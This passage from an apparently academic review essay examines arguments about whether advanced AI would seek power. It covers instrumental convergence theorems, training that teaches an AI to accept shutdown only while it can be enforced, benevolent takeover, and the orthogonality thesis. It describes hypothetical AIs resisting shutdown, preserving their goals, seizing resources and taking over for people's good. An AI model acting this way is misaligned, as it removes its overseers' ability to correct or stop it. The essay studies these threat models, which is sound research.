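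Many pairs of positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/9. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves each of the others with 1/12. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, where it can rule the disaster out, to the second, where the disaster still has a 1/12 chance of happening. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers the second position, where it has a 1/4 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/9. A random agent could have either kind of goal, so one can't say which position it is more likely to choose without knowing more about how its goals arose. Tarsney proves that, for this reason, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what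 random agents will choose.

The prediction improves when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both of the agents just described would then get exactly what they want, and near-absolute power would be nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and have to give up a quiet private life. But an agent with an aversion to seizing power might still refuse the chance. Tarsney expects such an aversion to be no more likely than an attraction to power in an agent we know nothing about, but that would no longer hold if developers had deliberately trained the agent to have the aversion.

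### From more choices to control over people

Tarsney's results about inclusion treat an outcome as the same however the agent reaches it. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow lets the agent care about the route too, and finds much less convergence. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assigns a random value to every complete way the world could go, including what Sia does. Each world is as likely to get a good value as an equally bad one, and its value carries no information about the value of any other world. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. For example, if she wants to calculate the digits of pi, she might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn humanity's atoms into computers.

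When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she is slightly biased towards those with more predictable results. If an act could lead to many different worlds, the good and bad ones tend to average out, so that act is less likely to be her favourite. In Gallow's illustration, the three acts have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being her favourite. This bias wouldn't obviously lead to more technology or intelligence, since the effects of both are hard to predict.

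Two more biases appear when Sia makes a series of choices. Suppose that each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. On the first day she compares one prize with the best of all the later ones, so she'll probably wait. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits with probability 9/10.

She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she'll soon choose between A and B, and changing her desires now would make her choose B. If she keeps them, she can choose whichever she prefers today. The three possible outcomes are A with her current desires, B with her current desires, and B with altered desires. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3, since two of the three outcomes involve keeping them. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward,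 Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow thinks these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe. An option can leave Sia more choices and still be more likely to kill her. Suppose she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and then face the same choice again if she survives. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a random Sia who commits to a plan in advance will probably pull the trigger. Killing people also wouldn't necessarily give her more choices, since some of her choices come from dealing with other agents.

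A reader who commented on a draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that he was comparing the wrong things. If nine of Sia's ten possible plans begin with improving her technology, and she is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, her favourite will begin that way nine times in ten. Gallow replied that there may be more plans that start by gaining power, but that these plans also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be larger. The objection doesn't refute his theorem, but it weakens the conclusion he draws from it, because instrumental convergence is mainly a claim about the first steps of a plan.

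Thorstad objects that even if most random agents would avoid shutdown and keep their options open, this wouldn't show that they would disempower humanity. If an AI already has a goal that would disempower people, its resistance to shutdown helps explain why they can't stop it, but not why it has that goal. In Turner's sense, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which might include saving the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They didn't prove this, and they say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

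Tarsney illustrates the gap with a group of friends ordering pizza, all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza and takes nothing from the others. He adds that power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. This partly answers Thorstad. If developers want to shut down an AI that wants to keep running, the AI can't be sure of doing so while they can reach the off switch. But the conflict is at first only over that switch, and the AI might disable it or copy itself elsewhere without seizing control of the world.

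### What should be counted?

The result in the small case depends on how many outcomes each option offers. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave, and in every state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 90 states and the rest of the world offers nine outcomes, a random agent enters Dreamland with probability 90/99, or about 91%. The symmetry argument would then imply that engineers can make an AI safe by adding enough harmless states for it to choose from.

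Thorstad thinks the theorem's defenders face a dilemma. If they accept the conclusion, the danger is easy to fix. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, they can no longer argue that an agent will avoid shutdown merely because shutdown is one state among many.

The best reply is probably to count only the differences that agents are likely to care about. Many goals distinguish a world full of paperclips from a world full of cities, but few distinguish one night of counting sheep from another. This reply restores the reason to avoid shutdown, but it assumes something about what agents tend to want. It also casts doubt on Gallow's model, in which how much an agent values one world is independent of how much it values another. An agent that wants paperclips will value two worlds almost equally if they differ only in the position of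 one paperclip.

Thorstad also objects to swapping rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap those numbers, we describe a person who would rob her, but we learn nothing about how Thorstad will behave, or how easily he could have turned out that way. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

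A defender can answer that the theorems were meant for agents whose goals we don't know, whereas Thorstad knows his own. That partly describes the situation of developers, who can't yet read an AI's goals reliably. But being unsure what an agent wants doesn't by itself give us reason to consider every goal equally likely. We can know nothing about a stranger's character and still think they are more likely to want breakfast than to want to kill someone. Treating all goals as equally likely has to be justified by some fact about how the agent acquired its goals.

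### A trained AI is not a random draw

The researchers who proved these results recognise that training doesn't pick goals at random. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Gallow calls it a fair concern that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to perform that task, but he sets this concern aside. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AIs will be close to random, but he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

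All of these models represent ignorance by a symmetric distribution over goals, but training is meant to break that symmetry. Suppose that developers ask an AI to shut down. Accepting leads to one outcome, while refusing lets it choose among *n* others. Before training, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Training might favour acceptance in two ways.

Training might make accepting shutdown *w* times as likely to be the AI's favourite outcome as any one of the *n* other outcomes. The probability of refusal is then *n*/(*n* + *w*). Or training might make a fraction *q* of AIs prefer accepting shutdown, whatever their other options, and leave the rest with random goals. The probability of refusal is then (1 − *q*) × *n*/(*n* + 1).

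| What training achieves | Refusal with 9 other outcomes | Refusal with 999 other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 99.9% |
| Acceptance becomes 99 times as likely to be the favourite as any other single outcome (*w* = 99) | 8.3% | 91% |
| Nine in ten AIs acquire a general preference for acceptance (*q* = 0.9) | 9% | 10% |

The two kinds of training look almost equally successful with nine alternatives, but with 999, the first has nearly stopped working while the second works about as well as before. Thorstad's honesty is of the second kind, since it covers crimes nobody has invented yet. An AI that had only learned to reject a list of known ways to resist shutdown would be closer to the first, and a superintelligence would be good at finding ways that weren't on the list.

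Training could also break the symmetry by making an AI more likely to refuse shutdown than in the random case. If developers reward an AI for finishing long tasks, they may favour goals that shutdown would interrupt. But the reward function alone doesn't determine whether the AI refuses, because an AI need not adopt reward as its goal. *The Veto Variable* cites Turner himself for the view that trained policies don't optimise reward.

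Thorstad expects training to go well enough. He thinks a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that its own shutdown is better than disempowering humanity. A theorem about random goals can't show whether training will produce an AI that acts on that conclusion, which is an empirical question.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) tried to account for training mathematically. They considered all the goals compatible with what an agent experienced in training, and argued that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Training removes goals that produce bad behaviour where developers can see it, but the remaining goals may still lead to different behaviour outside training. For example, an AI might have learned to accept shutdown always, or only when its developers could enforce it. It would behave the same way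 in training in either case, because developers can't safely give it near-absolute power to test it.

Suppose that 90% of AIs accept shutdown throughout training, but half of that 90% have learned the narrower rule. Once developers can no longer enforce shutdown, those AIs choose as if their goals were random, as do the 10% that training never changed. Together, these two groups make up 55% of the AIs. With nine outcomes available besides shutdown, each AI in these groups has a 90% chance of refusing it. The overall probability of refusal therefore rises from 9% to 0.55 × 0.9, or about 50%, even though the AIs haven't changed since training.

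## Would an AI that really cared about people still seek power over them?

Suppose training succeeds and produces a superintelligence that cares about people as a decent person does. It would still have uses for resources and reasons to survive. An AI that wants to rid the world of malaria needs laboratories and computers, and it can't finish the job if somebody switches it off. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot also applies to a robot nurse. The AI's concern for people would limit the means it accepts. It might raise money by selling a vaccine, but it wouldn't divert a hospital's electricity to its own computers.

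Thorstad similarly refuses to rob a bank because, although he could use the money, his other values outweigh it. He admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, but says he wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain. A superintelligence could gain far more from a single act than any bank robber, so its concern for people might need to be stronger than Thorstad's.

### How much concern is enough?

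In the earlier example, an attempt to seize resources that failed one time in ten raised an AI's chance of achieving its goal from 0.6 to 0.81, a gain of 0.21. If the AI also cares about the people it would take from, we can count fully achieving its goal as worth 1 and subtract an amount *h* for the harm the attempt does to them, whether or not it succeeds. The AI then rejects the attempt whenever *h* is greater than 0.21. If it minds the harm half as much as it wants its goal, *h* is 0.5 and it leaves people alone. It would do so even if the attempt couldn't fail, because the gain would then be only 0.3.

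Very slight concern for people is enough to keep an AI from seeking power over them when it has little to gain. Bostrom's AI with 32 paperclips stood to gain only about 0.0005 by taking over the world's computers, so it would never attempt this if it gave the harm a weight of even 0.001.

These results depend on the goal having a maximum value of 1, and many benevolent goals have no obvious maximum. An AI that wants as many people as possible to live happily could always use more land and energy to support more of them. Suppose success would let it do *k* times as much good as before, while the peaceful option is still worth 0.6. The attempt then gains 0.81*k* − 0.6, which grows without limit as *k* grows.

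| Weight on the harm (*h*) | The AI makes the attempt once success is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 0.21 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 1,235 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1.23 million |

If an AI gives human interests a fixed weight, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them, however large that weight is. Thorstad calls it rapid swamping when an AI values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of success outweighs the disempowerment of humanity. An AI that cares a great deal about the people alive today can still do this if it also cares about the trillions who might live later.

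The calculation leaves out what the AI could achieve without harming anybody. If it could support most of those future people from deserts or other planets, the peaceful option would be worth far more than 0.6, and the AI would gain only the difference by taking what people already use. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on their book's website, that an AI can have both Earth's resources and those elsewhere. They compare people with chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many humans care about them and try to protect them. Humans have plenty of other land, but they also want the forests. The comparison fits a divided society better than a single agent, since the people who clear the forests are often not the ones who care about the chimpanzees. But it does show that other priorities can outweigh mild concern.

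An AI can also always want more resources even if their total value to it is limited. Suppose the first unit of resources is worth 1/2 to it, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. It always prefers another unit, but all the units together are never worth more than 1, so a weight above 1 on the harm would always outweigh them. Whether resources could outweigh a caring AI's concern about harm therefore depends on how quickly additional resources lose their value to it, not only on whether it wants more.

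A designer might try to prevent swamping by giving the harm infinite weight. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, advises against such absolute bans. Almost any statement has some small chance of counting as a lie, so an AI with an absolute ban on lying might do nothing but try to reduce that chance. Absolute bans can also conflict, leaving no option that satisfies them all. Carlsmith favours finite weights, which developers would have to balance. If the weight is too low, the reasons to seek power outweigh it, and if it is too high, the AI becomes too cautious to be useful. He allows that an exception might make sense for acts such as killing everyone and taking over the world, where people could accept the drawbacks of a rigid rule.

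Developers could limit the AI's goals instead. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, distinguish open-ended goals such as maximising pleasure, which have no limits in time or space, from closed-ended ones such as having fun tonight. They report Sharadin's objection that extreme amounts of power don't generally promote a goal better than moderate amounts. They answer that extreme amounts would help with many open-ended goals, that developers have strong incentives to build AIs with such goals, and that a sufficiently superior AI would lose little by disempowering humanity. Carlsmith agrees that companies will want AIs that pursue results over several years, but he sees no clear commercial demand for one that aims to optimise every galaxy for the rest of time.

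A modest goal isn't a complete safeguard either. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lazy person who has a reasonable chance of creating a much harder-working servant. Creating the servant might be about as easy as doing the work, and the servant might not be lazy. An AI that cared about people would at least have a reason to worry about what a servant it created might do to them.

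### Carlsmith's four factors

The example so far has combined everything that might stop an AI into a single number. Carlsmith separates four factors by comparing an AI's best plan for gaining power in unauthorised ways with its best alternative:

- Satisfaction is how much the AI likes the peaceful alternative.
- Ambition is how much it values the power it would have if the plan succeeded.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power.
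- Failure aversion is how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails.

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but even then she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million under those conditions. Her inhibition includes her dislike of lying and stealing, and her failure aversion includes her fear of the police.

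Carlsmith doesn't assume that an agent adds these factors up exactly, but a simple formula shows how they interact. If *p* is the chance of failure, the employee steals when

(1 − *p*) × ambition − inhibition − *p* × failure aversion > satisfaction

Suppose her satisfaction is 10, her ambition 40, her inhibition 15 and her failure aversion 30. The first row of the table shows her choice with these values, and the other rows show what she chooses when her chance of failure or her scruples are different.

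| Case | Chance of failure | Inhibition | Value of stealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | 50% | 15 | −10 | Keeps her job |
| The same values, with success almost certain | 1% | 15 | 24.3 | Steals |
| Stronger scruples | 1% | 35 | 4.3 | Keeps her job |
| Stronger scruples that don't apply to this method | 1% | 0 | 39.3 | Steals |

In the second row, her values haven't changed. Part of what kept her honest was the risk of failure, and nobody could have discovered this by watching her at work. Power might also change values, but even without such a change, a superintelligence could behave worse than a person with the same values.

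A chemist who could poison her rich uncle and get away with it isn't deterred by risk, but her concern for him still restrains her in three ways. It makes the act repugnant to her, makes an inheritance gained by killing him worth less to her, and makes her happier with things as they are. The popular reply to the pessimists therefore has a real basis in Carlsmith's framework, because a takeover that killed people would be worth less to an AI that cared about them.

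Carlsmith thinks that if a superintelligence could take over easily and by many routes, failure aversion would hardly matter, because failure would be so unlikely. Inhibition would matter less, because the AI could probably find a route that its inhibitions allowed. It would then choose to take over if it valued control even a little more than its best alternative. Carlsmith expects that an AI with an easy route will often have many routes, but he notes that it might not. For example, if the only easy route involved killing people, an AI that refused to kill would still be safe.

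Carlsmith doesn't assume that a superintelligence would have such an overwhelming advantage. By the time anyone builds one, many slightly weaker AIs may already be working on computer security and oversight, and rival companies may have AIs of similar strength. But he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have the advantage if progress were very fast. Societies usually prevent crime both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith wants developers to do both with AIs, so that an AI's motives don't have to be good enough for every possible situation.

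Developers could also try to lower the AI's ambition, even to the point where it dislikes having power over people. This would give it a reason to avoid every way of gaining such power. Thorstad thinks most people already have a similar aversion, since they find world domination unappealing, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Neither claim rests on an experiment, and it is hard to see what experiment could test either one, because nobody has ever had that opportunity.

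### Would a perfectly benevolent AI take control?

Concern for people might be a motive for ruling them. Carlsmith points out that the classic argument for expecting an AI takeover applies about as strongly to an AI whose long-term values are exactly right. An AI that ranks outcomes by how good they are for people would see wars and diseases that it could prevent if it were in charge. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI that people could safely leave to run the future without further human input. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith, who by then worked at Anthropic, said that the old vision of success was still a takeover, in which the AI would do perfect things with the universe but wouldn't let anybody shut it down.

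Suppose a benevolent AI thinks people have a 10% chance of ruining their future if they stay in charge, and that it could reduce this to 1% by taking over. Let a good future under human control be worth 1, a ruined one 0, and a good future under the AI's control 1 − *c*, where *c* is the value the AI places on people governing themselves. Human control is then worth 0.9, and AI control is worth 0.99 × (1 − *c*). The AI takes over unless *c* is greater than about 0.09, meaning that it considers self-government to be more than about 9% of the value of a good future.

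One could object that an AI with perfect human values would care about self-government at least that much. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but says it isn't the standard picture. Even if the objection is right, an AI that looks only at outcomes would want as much self-government as possible over the whole future, so it might still seize power for ten years to prevent a human dictatorship that would last a thousand. People might later be grateful if the AI had predicted the dictatorship correctly, but otherwise they would have lost their freedom to a mistake they had no power to correct.

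A benevolent takeover need not kill anyone, and people might be healthier and richer afterwards. This is very different from the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But people would still be disempowered if the AI never gave control back. They would also depend completely on the AI having the right values, so even a slight error in those values would be serious.

### Judging the act instead of the outcome

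Decent people don't judge everything by its results. A decent doctor wouldn't secretly kill one patient for his organs to save five others, and most people wouldn't want her to. Carlsmith thinks a safe AI should mainly rely on action-based motivations, which concern the act itself rather than its results. An agent with an action-based motivation against lying refuses to tell a lie now, even if it predicts that it will tell five later as a result. An agent that wanted to minimise the number of lies would tell the first one to avoid the other five.

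The same difference affects how an AI responds to being shut down. An AI that wants to follow as many human instructions as possible over its lifetime has a reason to refuse an instruction to shut down, since obeying would prevent it from following any later ones. An AI that considers only whether its present act follows the instructions will shut down. Such an AI could still work hard towards distant results when people asked it to. Carlsmith compares it to a virtuous person who tries hard to save children's lives because that is what virtue requires in the circumstances.

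Carlsmith suggests that these motivations may work like filters. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing to say. Similarly, an AI could rule out seizing power without trying to be as obedient as possible. Even an AI that did look for the most honest act would have no obvious reason to conquer the world, because a single honest act doesn't take much power. But an AI that wanted to maximise honesty throughout the future could use all the power it could get.

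An AI that cared about people would sometimes have to refuse an instruction, for example if its owner told it to help with a massacre. In his talk, Carlsmith suggested that it could act like a conscientious objector, refusing to take part in something immoral but not interfering when people try to retrain it or shut it down. He also pointed out that most people resist being killed or brainwashed, yet they obey laws and cooperate with others instead of trying to kill them. So an AI may not have to be completely obedient to be safe, although he added that humans haven't had the chance to become dictators of the universe.

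### Harmful courses that scruples miss

An AI may find a harmful course of action that its scruples don't forbid. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. If an AI refuses to lie but has a strong reason to seek power, it will look for a way to get power without lying. It may also test exactly what counts as lying, since carefully chosen true statements can mislead people. Carlsmith notes that, under the classic argument, even an AI with the highest human ideals of virtue and perfect long-term goals would take over, though it would do so in a virtuous way.

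An AI could gain power over people without lying, stealing or threatening anybody. It might run farms, hospitals and power stations so well and so cheaply that people willingly handed over one after another, until they could no longer manage without it. Whether the AI had done anything wrong would depend on whether it had a duty to warn them or to refuse some of the work, and ordinary morality offers little guidance about duties on that scale.

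Scruples can also fail to cover what an AI causes others to do. An AI that hates lying might build another AI that lies on its behalf, unless it also minds creating liars. Its scruple might also stop applying if it came to understand the world through new concepts, none of which matched its old idea of a lie. And an AI that deferred to people only because it was unsure what they wanted would lose its reason to defer once it was sure. Until then, it would have a reason to find out in ways they might hate, such as scanning their brains.

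Carlsmith thinks the problem may be manageable if developers can control an AI's inhibitions well. They could give it inhibitions against lying, manipulating people, hacking, doing anything the developers wouldn't approve of at the time, and taking over by any means. The last two are much broader than a list of forbidden methods, so they would cover many routes nobody had thought of. They resemble the general preference for accepting shutdown, which kept working as the alternatives multiplied. But a broad rule still has to be interpreted well. Developers might disapprove of an AI running every hospital in the country, but approve of each step towards it.

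Concern about outcomes covers these gaps better, because it applies whatever route the AI takes. An AI that wants people to remain in control will notice that they are losing it even if no individual step breaks a rule. But concern about outcomes can be outweighed by a larger gain, or lead the AI to take over for people's own good. A firm rule against seizing power would help to prevent both. An AI with both kinds of motivation would therefore be safer than one with either alone, as long as developers could give it both.

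### Must a capable agent become a consistent maximiser?

This assumes that a superintelligence can have action-based motivations. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky as a strong proponent of the view that powerful AIs will behave as if they maximised one consistent utility function, because inconsistency wastes resources. Omohundro's example of such waste is a driver who circles between three cities. On this view, an AI that refuses to tell one lie and so ends up telling five looks inconsistent, and a sufficiently capable AI might be expected to lose its scruples as it becomes more efficient.

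Carlsmith is very sceptical, because an honest agent's preferences don't have to conflict at a single moment, as the driver's do. Each day, the agent can rank its options consistently while giving great weight to not lying that day. Described this way, its utility function changes from day to day, but Carlsmith sees nothing in the theorems that rules this out, since they don't mention time. He also doubts that they determine how any real system must behave.

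The size of the loss matters too, as Bostrom noted. Carlsmith remarks that charisma and energy seem to matter far more to success in the real world than having preferences that nobody can exploit, so a person who wants to get ahead might gain more from going to the gym than from fixing their preferences. This is a good reason to doubt that selection for success will remove every scruple, but it is less reassuring about scruples that are a serious disadvantage. Carlsmith himself raises a more practical worry. An AI that can't break the law will find it harder to make money, at least where it could get away with breaking it, so the more effectively an AI pursues profit, the more pressure there will be on its rule against breaking the law.

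In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that training produces this sort of relentlessness. OpenAI trained an earlier model, o1, on difficult questions by reinforcing chains of reasoning that reached correct answers. The model learned to notice its errors, go back and look for other approaches, which Yudkowsky regards as parts of "going hard". An AI with these habits might well look for ways around a rule, but its persistence doesn't show that it wants to escape its own scruples. A researcher who works relentlessly to cure a disease may work just as hard to avoid harming the patients in the trial.

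An AI also doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser to be dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider an AI whose behaviour comes from many competing rules of thumb it learned in training. They expect that any AGI, meaning an AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people, would still be able to plan and would notice that power is useful. Even an AI that couldn't plan might have learned habits of seeking power because they worked. So inconsistency won't protect people from an AI without scruples, though the consistency argument gives little reason to think an AI with strong scruples must lose them.

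### One open-ended drive among many

Another argument from Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't require the AI to be single-minded. They expect training to give it many preferences. Most might be easy to satisfy, like a diver's preference for oxygen, which stops mattering once there is enough air. But others might be insatiable, and they think even one of those would make the AI prefer to use all the remaining resources in the universe, because it would still want more after its other preferences were satisfied. If each of 100 preferences had an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one was.

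They give two other ways an AI could remain unsatisfied. It might never be certain that it had achieved its goal, like the AI that keeps counting its 32 paperclips, or it might want to protect something until the end of time, such as the red paint on one car. An AI has little to gain from removing a little remaining doubt, so slight concern for people would again be enough to stop it. The danger is greater if the AI counts every additional year that the car stays red as a further success, because then the value of defending the car has no obvious limit.

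Carlsmith questions the first step of the argument, since an AI might not have many different drives. It could care only about some strange version of its training reward. His more important objection is that one ambitious drive gives an AI a reason to take over the world, but its inhibitions and aversion to failure could outweigh that reason, especially if people have blocked some of the ways to do it. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares usually imagine an AI so dominant that it could take over with almost no effort or risk, so any benefit would be enough. He considers that a poor assumption for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help people make later AIs safe.

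The counting argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If an AI has 100 drives and each has a 5% chance of opposing power over people, then it is just as likely that at least one of them does. The outcome depends on how strong the drives are and what they cover, which their number doesn't determine. An inhibition has to cover every route to power, because a drive towards power needs only one acceptable route. But if the AI's other drives include real concern for the people who would lose control, that concern counts against every harmful route at once.

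Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have to give something up to leave people alone, and that it would need a reason to do so. An AI that cared about people would have one, so their argument is much weaker for such an AI than for one that doesn't care. Yet their own example of an insatiable preference is the wish to make the world better, which they hope their readers have. Very few people with that wish try to seize power over everyone else. Some don't try because they think it would be wrong, and others may not try only because they know they would fail.

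## Does greater intelligence bring empathy or morality with it?

An AI that cared enough about people would leave them alone in many situations where an indifferent one wouldn't. According to the popular form of the empathy objection, nobody has to give a superintelligence this concern, because it would acquire it simply by being clever. Set out as an argument, the version that Yudkowsky and Soares describe on the website If Anyone Builds It has three premises:

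1. A superintelligence would fully understand human suffering.
2. Anyone who fully understands suffering cares about it.
3. Anyone who cares about suffering won't cause it for gain.

The third premise is too strong as stated, because a large enough gain outweighs slight concern, but it is reasonable for strong concern. The first premise is also plausible, because predicting what people feel and do is a cognitive task, and a superintelligence far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Impact of intelligence on social cognition in mentally disordered offenders* notes that people with higher IQs tend to be better at reading others. So the argument depends mainly on the second premise.

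A mind can represent a wish without having it. A detective, for example, can work out exactly how much a murderer wanted an inheritance without wanting it herself. Someone who thinks intelligence brings empathy can argue that to feel pain is usually to want it to stop, so a mind that represented someone's agony accurately would have to represent that wish as well. But this doesn't show that the mind would share the wish.

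Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It considers rebuilding itself to pursue happiness instead. It correctly simulates the happy machine it would become and correctly predicts that this machine would never want to change back, but it declines because it also predicts that there would be fewer cubes. They compare this to a pill that would make a person obsessed with titanium cubes. The person may know they would be glad afterwards to have taken it, but that gives them no reason to take it now. The example describes, without any obvious contradiction, a mind that understands a feeling and isn't moved by it. However, Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate a very simple mind, so the example is little evidence of which minds developers will build.

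### Bostrom's case for orthogonality

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, which contradicts the idea that intelligence brings kindness. He warns against judging the range of possible minds by the people we know. In his example, the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien might care about food, injury or its young, because it would have evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these.

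Bostrom mainly argues that intelligence, meaning skill at prediction and planning, can serve any goal. A program that finds the fastest route across a city works equally well for an ambulance driver and a bank robber. He allows some exceptions, though neither gives an intelligent system a reason to be kind. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

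The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, learning more about suffering would never be enough to produce concern. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

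Bostrom also considers a man invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be intelligent, since he could book all his painful operations for Tuesdays and plan the rest of his life brilliantly.

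The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that intelligence and morality are hard to separate in practice. Partly because of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, he suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, a system with high general intelligence might have a moral sensitivity that nobody could remove without damaging its other abilities. Railton claims only that there may be a deep connection, not that every superintelligence must be moral.

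Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that this confuses an ability with a goal. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world without necessarily caring about their conclusions. This is a good answer to arguments from skill at moral reasoning, but it is less decisive against Railton, whose "responsiveness" might include being moved. Dung says an opponent would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has certain final goals, and Railton's hypothesis could be developed into such a claim. For example, a child who felt nothing for anybody might learn less about people because she paid them less attention. But the claim would still have to be true of machines, which can learn about people in other ways.

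### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the argument that AI poses an extinction risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, concerns general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human abilities raised to a higher level. The second, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the two premises are about different things, they don't support the conclusion.

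One could try to use instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, but a program that plays superb chess and knows nothing beyond the board can't threaten anyone. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it also takes account of things beyond the board, such as its power supply. A person can take account of still more. An adult playing a small child may lose on purpose so that they both enjoy the game, or may stop playing to deal with something more important.

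Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that works out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everybody would improve its chances of winning. Yet under the theory, it seems unable to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can think about everything else would not also think about whether its goal is any good.

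In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a Go machine is fully able to consider whether killing everybody is bad, but that its conclusion depends on what "bad" means. Intelligence keeps a mind from accepting false statements, such as that the moon consists of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing everybody isn't bad, and a clever Go machine will see that. If "bad" means "causing more suffering than pleasure", the machine may agree that the killing would be bad and still have no reason to care. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

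Reflection would rarely change the machine's goal either, for the same reason that the chess robot would resist being altered to play checkers as well. A paperclip maximiser that asked whether protecting ecosystems would be a better aim would judge only by the number of paperclips. It could still change its goal for the sake of paperclips, as in Häggström's example, where a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser switches, and promises a mountain of them if it does.

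This answers the charge that the argument is invalid, though partly because Häggström chose a machine with one goal. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals because those goals conflict. A paperclip maximiser has no such conflicts, but an AI with a hundred assorted preferences would have many, and it could use some preferences to judge others. If concern for people were among those preferences, reflection might strengthen or discard it, but reflection couldn't strengthen a concern the AI didn't have.

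In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that at least some people become kinder as they learn and reflect, but they think this depends on what those people already wanted to become. An AI might also have preferences about its own preferences, but they expect these to point in some strange direction. That prediction rests on their wider view that training produces strange preferences. Their claim that moral growth depends on what someone already wanted to become is more important here, and it doesn't rely on that view.

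### Moral truths that move whoever knows them

In a more ambitious version of the objection, a superintelligence would be moral whatever its designers had done. This follows if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent who knows them will act on them. Häggström calls this combination of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that if it is true, most of his own reasoning fails and the paperclip maximiser would give up paperclips. He also admits that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that a mind can keep such a goal, which is the point in dispute.

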